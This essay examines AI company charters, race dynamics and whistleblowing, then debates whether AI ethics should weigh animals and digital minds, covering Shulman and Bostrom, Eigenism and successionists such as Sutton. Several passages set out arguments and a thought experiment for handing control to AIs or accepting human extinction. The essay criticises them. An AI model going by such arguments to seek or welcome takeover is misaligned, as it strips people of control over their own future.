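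The two companies' position makes sense if each fears being the only one to slow down. Suppose two laboratories each get 8 points if both slow down and 5 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 2 and the other gets 10. Each laboratory does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer an agreement to slow down. A company devoted to humanity might also race if it believed a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. Amodei argues along these lines that Anthropic can raise safety standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier.

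That may be true, but it can justify almost any step that keeps a company ahead. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI treated falling behind a careful rival as a reason to help that rival. Neither company now seems to plan for a case where losing would best serve its mission.

Both companies accept limited costs, so Lévesque is wrong if "any tensions" includes small ones. Kreps told Ortutay that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The largest question so far has been whether to slow down alone, and both companies have chosen to keep competing until others agree to stop.

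### What a researcher can do

Suppose an OpenAI researcher working on a companion chatbot concludes that it will make lonely users more dependent without helping them. The charter doesn't give the researcher a right to stop the project. The balancing duty belongs to the directors, who could reply that many users enjoy the product and that its revenue pays for medical research.

The researcher's options depend on how the chatbot fails. If it is dangerous, OpenAI's safety committee can halt it, and the directors must not consider profit when they decide. If it is merely useless, or benefits only the company, no one has a comparable power to intervene. The researcher can try to persuade managers, ask to move to another project, or resign.

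The law is similarly selective about which reports of danger it protects. Under SB 53, large AI developers may not punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so someone who designs chatbots may fall outside it. The rule also does not protect a researcher who reports a product because they believe it is slowly making millions of people lonelier.

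Company whistleblowing policies, which set out who can report a concern and what it can be about, may go further. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies, including Anthropic, about these policies in a survey for its 2025 safety index. A researcher should check whether a company's policy covers breaches of the mission or only safety and illegal conduct, and whether it allows reports to the board. At Anthropic, it would also help to allow reports to the trustees, because they can replace directors but need to know about a problem to act on it.

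A researcher who owns enough shares could in principle sue. Once Anthropic's shares are listed, an employee would need $2 million of them, and several colleagues could combine smaller holdings to reach that amount. Whoever sued would still have to show that the directors had failed to balance the company's interests, which is very hard if the board discussed the project and recorded its reasons. Anthropic's employees will also have a special class of shares that lets them vote on a few matters. If the founders need those votes to overrule the trust, employees who think the trust is right can withhold them.

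Researchers have had more influence in groups, because a company cannot easily replace many of them at once. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a joint warning about the dangers of advanced AI (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). Constantin mentions a July 2026 appeal with 1,134 signatories from AI companies among the calls that preceded OpenAI's proposal for shared limits. Such appeals don't bind anyone, but they make it harder for a director who has to balance profit against the public benefit to claim that nobody raised the problem.

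## Whether only humans should count

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise in their charters to benefit humanity, but neither promise covers animals or AI systems. Many philosophers think that any being that can feel pleasure and pain has interests that matter, whatever its species. If they are right, research that helps people at the expense of other beings may do more harm than good.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that this wider concern could itself be dangerous. The essay, a guest commentary from September, argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of happy AIs. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, attributes it to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Effective altruists try to find the ways of doing good that achieve the most. The essay makes three main claims:

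- Utilitarianism gives no preference to humans.
- AIs could gain far more from resources than people can.
- People with utilitarian views shape how companies develop AI.

The first claim is correct for total utilitarianism, the version the essay discusses. This theory ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being across all beings that can feel, so a unit of happiness counts the same in a person, a shrimp or a machine. A utilitarian can still defend looking after one's own children, because parents usually do it better than strangers would. But under this theory, neither being one's own child nor being human makes a child's happiness matter more.

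### How much AIs could gain

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains why AIs that are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake, might benefit more from resources than people do. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being. The philosopher Robert Nozick had called such a being a "utility monster" and used it to argue against utilitarianism, which seems to require everyone else to give the monster all they have.

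Shulman and Bostrom's reasons cover all the main theories of well-being:

- Cost: if the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would buy 120 months of life instead of one.
- Speed: a mind that ran a thousand times faster than a brain could live through a thousand years of experience in one.
- Pleasure: evolution probably made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing and no single meal matters as much. Designers of digital minds could remove that limit.
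- Desires: a digital mind could want things that are trivially easy to provide, such as the existence of at least fourteen stars.
- Objective goods: it might know more, achieve more and keep up deeper friendships for longer.

They also include the speed at which software can be copied. David Mathers objects in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* that this confuses individuals with groups. A million digital minds may together have a stronger claim than one person, even if none of them benefits more from a dollar than that person does.

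Nobody knows whether such minds will exist. *Digital Minds*, a set of research questions on the subject, points out that the designs that produce consciousness may have little commercial value. If companies did have a reason to build conscious AI, the number of these minds could grow very quickly.

Giving equal moral status to large numbers of digital minds would cause problems for non-utilitarians too. Suppose a country of 100 million people pays everyone a basic income of $1,000 a month, and 9.9 billion digital minds with equal moral status become entitled to it. The same budget would then pay each recipient $10 a month, which might run a digital mind but would not feed a person. If the digital minds could also vote, they would make up 99% of the electorate. To avoid this, the country would have to treat them unequally or limit how fast they multiply. Shulman and Bostrom think a limit could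 be fair, since societies would probably restrict human reproduction too if people could produce a baby every few minutes.

### What Shulman and Bostrom propose

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They favour making the third more likely. *Suicidal Compassion* reports the percentages correctly but likens the result to keeping humans in a terrarium. It omits that Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to make the world many orders of magnitude richer, which is why people might accept so small a share. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times what humanity has today, but if it grew only a thousandfold, humanity would be left with a tenth of what it has today.

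They estimate that the third division is about 99.99% as good as possible for a total utilitarian, and perhaps 90% or more for someone who cares only about humans. So even a strict utilitarian has a reason to share. If trying to take everything for AIs carried a 1% risk of a war that destroyed all value, it would achieve 99% of the maximum on average, compared with about 99.99% from sharing peacefully.

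The essay's best reply is that utilitarians do not control how AI develops and may have to choose between protecting humanity and increasing expected well-being. Suppose that keeping people in charge guarantees human survival but leaves only a 50% chance that a vast population of happy AIs will exist. Handing over control raises that chance to 90% but carries a 20% risk of human extinction. If nearly all the possible well-being belongs to the AIs, a total utilitarian should hand over control, because losing humanity would barely reduce the total. *The standard case for delaying AI* similarly argues that moral value could survive human extinction, since AIs might build a civilisation of their own.

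Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that simple utilitarianism implies that people should give everything to super-beneficiaries and "let humanity perish" once it is no longer useful. But they recommend a compromise, partly because any moral theory might be wrong, and they warn that a naive way of respecting digital minds could be disastrous for humanity. The essay is therefore right about the theory, but misleading when it uses their paper to show that some philosophers seem comfortable with surrendering the future to AIs. A fairer criticism is that nobody has designed the institutions their compromise depends on, which would have to protect humans indefinitely from far more numerous and capable machines.

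### Who holds these views

The essay's evidence about the people who build AI is much weaker, because it comes from one researcher's estimates rather than a survey. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the ARCHES agenda on preventing human extinction, estimates that about 5% of AI professionals would accept extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10% because AI will be morally superior.

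In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a 2024 post, Critch estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, seem okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, who were not a random sample. His estimate covered every motive, including hatred of humanity and romantic attachment to AI. The two groups in the essay would add up to 15% if they did not overlap, more than his upper estimate for all motives combined. The figures are too rough to show which motive is more common. Also, not everyone who thinks AI will be morally superior is a utilitarian, since some may expect it to behave better, not to feel happier.

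The essay mostly tries to show that utilitarians have influence by listing friendships, marriages and past jobs that connect senior staff at AI companies with effective altruism. These connections are real, but they don't show what any of those people would do if human survival conflicted with the happiness of AIs. The essay accepts that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction, and it gives no example of a company putting AIs' interests ahead of people's. Its clearest example of someone who wants to hand over control is Matthew Adelstein, a philosopher who has worked at a think tank. He argues that "philosophically reflective AIs" would be more likely than humans to get important moral questions right.

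### The case for counting animals

Concern for animals doesn't depend on whether machines can feel. Brian Kateman, who campaigns for people to eat fewer animal products, argues in *The real AI nightmare* (Los Angeles Times) that the danger is AI that does exactly what humans want. Factory farms already confine billions of animals, and AI could help them confine more, with fewer workers to notice cruelty. Meat and fish producers have begun testing systems that feed animals, monitor their growth and control them with sounds or electric shocks.

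In the academic paper *AI Ethics: The Case for Including Animals*, the philosopher Peter Singer and the researcher Yip Fai Tse argued that AI ethics should consider animals. They pointed out that writers on the subject rarely mention them, although AI affects animals on farms and on roads where self-driving cars may hit them.

Counting animals can change a decision even if they count for less than people. Suppose a system packs more chickens into each barn. This makes meat cheaper, which gives 1,000 customers 1 unit of benefit each, but the crowding causes 10,000 chickens 2 units of suffering each. If only humans count, the system is beneficial. If a unit of chicken suffering counts *w* times as much as a unit of human benefit, the total is 1,000 − 20,000 × *w*. This is negative whenever *w* is above 0.05, so a laboratory that set *w* at 0.1 would have to turn the project down.

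Kateman wants "sentient alignment", in which AI acts in the interests of every being that can feel. He accepts that this might lead AI to ban animal testing or even destroy some ecosystems to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Drug researchers rely on animal tests, so a ban could harm some patients. Kateman quotes Singer as saying that it would still be a good outcome if a benevolent AI sometimes let the interests of animals or AIs outweigh those of humans.

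### Counting other beings without replacing people

Someone can count other beings and still reject replacement, because the argument for it also assumes, among other things, that creating a happy being is as good as making an existing one happier. Many philosophers deny this, and follow Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On that view, researchers have no duty to create blissful AIs, and would have a duty not to create them if they would harm existing people. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of the view also gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. A weaker version, which gives existing beings extra weight, avoids much of that problem.

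The argument also assumes that people have no right to keep what they have. Someone who believes in such rights can take an AI's suffering seriously without thinking that the AI may take a person's food whenever it would get more enjoyment from the energy. And anyone who gives priority to the worse off would be reluctant to help a super-beneficiary whose life was already wonderful.

Utilitarians also have practical reasons to oppose replacing humans with AIs. A reply on the effective altruists' forum notes that AIs may feel nothing, suffer, or fail to create a flourishing future. Another adds that anyone who wants a happy machine civilisation still has to solve the alignment problem, because a misaligned AI would pursue whatever goals it happened to have. A third responds that such an AI might look after its own well-being very effectively while wiping out humans. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog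 (2026) argues that making AI go well involves much more than avoiding extinction, but still calls extinction a serious risk.

These replies show that replacement is a bad bet for most people who care about other beings. They do not fully answer the essay, because a total utilitarian who was confident that AIs were happy would have fewer reasons to object to replacement.

### Reasons to put humans first

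Bernard Williams gave the best-known philosophical defence of favouring humans in "The Human Prejudice". He argued that people don't have to justify their concern for one another from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. Williams thought that if a human agreed with them, it would be fair to ask which side that person was on.

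*Alignment and succession* applies a similar idea to AI, arguing that people may defend their place in the world even if someone has "proved" that another arrangement would be better. A commenter called this self-defeating and asked what would follow if the post had itself proved that a future with humans in power was better.

Shulman and Bostrom raise a more serious objection, which is that people have used loyalty to their own kind to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. A defender of human priority needs to explain how it differs from racial supremacy. One answer is to limit what the loyalty permits. A parent may rescue their own child before a stranger's, but may not hurt the stranger's child to get their own into a better school. Similarly, people might put human needs first in an emergency and still have no right to torment chickens for slightly cheaper meat.

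Social ties are a weak reason for giving priority to all humans. Some people appeal to them because most of us owe more to our families and communities than to strangers. But Shulman and Bostrom observe that an AI assistant or adviser could become part of a community, and people might then have closer ties to it than to strangers on the other side of the world.

A better argument for giving humans priority in practice concerns who has the authority to decide. In the essay's thought experiment, the public votes to keep humans in control, and utilitarians then release AIs capable of taking over. Even if the utilitarians were right that this would increase total well-being, nobody gave them permission to decide for everyone else. Animals and AIs cannot vote, and majorities can be wrong. One reader of the essay observed that slave owners also disliked the conclusions of impartial ethics. These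 objections are reasons to try to persuade voters, but they don't justify overruling them in secret.

The essay goes further and suggests the US government should "block the influence" of utilitarians inside AI companies. That would punish people for what they believe. A law against releasing a powerful model without authorisation would deal with the same danger and also apply to employees who acted out of greed or carelessness.

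### Eigenism and its problems

The essay recommends a theory called Eigenism as an alternative to utilitarianism. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, starts from the idea that a person's identity is a pattern of memories, relationships and values, parts of which other beings also carry. One should care about each being in proportion to how much of one's own pattern it carries:

*S* = Σ *c*ᵢ × *w*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the well-being of being *i*, and *c*ᵢ is its connectedness to the person making the judgement. When several beings have the same piece of the pattern, its weight is divided equally among them. Suppose 60% of a woman's pattern is hers alone, she shares 20% only with her husband, and 20% is common to 100 people including both of them. Her own connectedness is 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.002 = 0.702. Her husband's is 0.102, and each of the other 98 people has 0.002.

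Hendrycks estimated the weights for a typical person. He calls them illustrative, and assumes that the AI companion can feel:

| Being | Connectedness |
|---|---|
| Oneself | 0.577 |
| Spouse | 0.093 |
| Close AI companion | 0.070 |
| Each parent | 0.026 |
| Best friend | 0.020 |
| Family dog | 0.0038 |
| All 7.8 billion foreign strangers together | 0.0049 |
| All chickens and fish together | 0.00036 |

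By these figures, an AI companion matters nearly three times as much as a parent and about 14 times as much as all foreign strangers combined. Readers on the effective altruists' forum noticed that the dog has about three-quarters as much weight as all those strangers. Hendrycks adds that people have separate reasons not to harm strangers, because everyone gains from living in a society that condemns cruelty. These are still strange results for a theory meant to protect humanity from AI, and they give farm animals almost no weight.

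Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* that similarity is the wrong thing to care about. Under Eigenism, Hendrycks' theory, people would have more reason to help someone who shared their favourite colour. Torturing a million copies of a person would be hardly any worse than torturing one, since the copies would share the moral weight. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that parents who save their own children act for the child's sake, not because the child carries part of their pattern.

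Eigenism makes replacement harder to justify than utilitarianism does, but does not rule it out either. Hendrycks proves that adding huge numbers of barely happy strangers would make a flourishing community worse off by its own standard, because they would take a share of its connectedness from happier people. But the essay's concern is blissful AIs, and for them the result can reverse. Suppose a community's members each have a well-being of 10, so *S* is 10. AIs that share only the general culture, 10% of the community's pattern, then replace them all. *S* is now 0.1 times the AIs' well-being, so the replacement raises *S* if each AI is over 10 times as happy as a person was.

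Hendrycks also hopes to make AI safe by giving each system a long, private history with particular people, so that harming them would mean harming part of itself. That might make an AI loyal to them, but an AI that cared mostly about one person could endanger everyone else if that person were a swindler.

### Succession by AI

Some people in AI would accept human extinction without caring much about anyone's happiness. Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, has said that succession to AI is inevitable and that "we should not resist" it. According to AI Frontiers, he has also said that extinction would be OK if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

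The writer David A. Price calls people like this "cheerful apocalyptics", according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a passage from Price's essay in which Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did wrong. Sutton also says he sees nothing sacred about human DNA.

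The disagreement is at least a decade old. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) describes a 2015 party where Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human.

Successionists differ over what they value. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes accelerationists, who want more intelligence and energy use in the universe. A civilisation of brilliant machines that felt nothing would satisfy them, but a utilitarian would see nothing good in it. Daniel Faggella is closer to the utilitarians. The essay describes a speech in which he called humanity a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and suggested that AI might carry the flame further.

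Sutton's position is harder to defend than concern for animals or digital minds. Even if succession is inevitable, that is no reason to welcome it, just as the certainty of death is no reason to avoid doctors. The comparison with children also overlooks that most parents expect their children to outlive them without killing them. People who merely want AIs to be treated well can agree with Williams that humans may defend themselves.

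### What companies tell their models

AI companies' published rules differ on whether anything besides humans counts. Microsoft's draft code of conduct puts people ahead of AI. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft goes further. The news site Aftermath quotes him as saying that "AIs cannot be people – or moral beings." If he is right, nobody has to weigh human interests against a machine's. But a company could give people priority without being certain that machines have no interests, and Suleyman's view does not apply to animals.

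Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats the model's moral status as deeply uncertain and includes the interests of non-human beings among the many things Claude should weigh. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to claim confidently that they were conscious or that they were not. Neither document specifies how much human benefit an animal's suffering could outweigh, so a model helping to design a chicken farm has no clear rule to follow.

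Researchers can at least test what models say about animals. Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues built AnimalHarmBench in 2025 from more than 4,000 questions, some taken from Reddit and others written by AI. Other language models judge whether each answer would make harm to animals more or less likely. Scores differed clearly between leading models and between kinds of animal. But the benchmark grades only text, and most of the animals that AI affects are on farms, where the system that controls their food and space may never answer a question about them.
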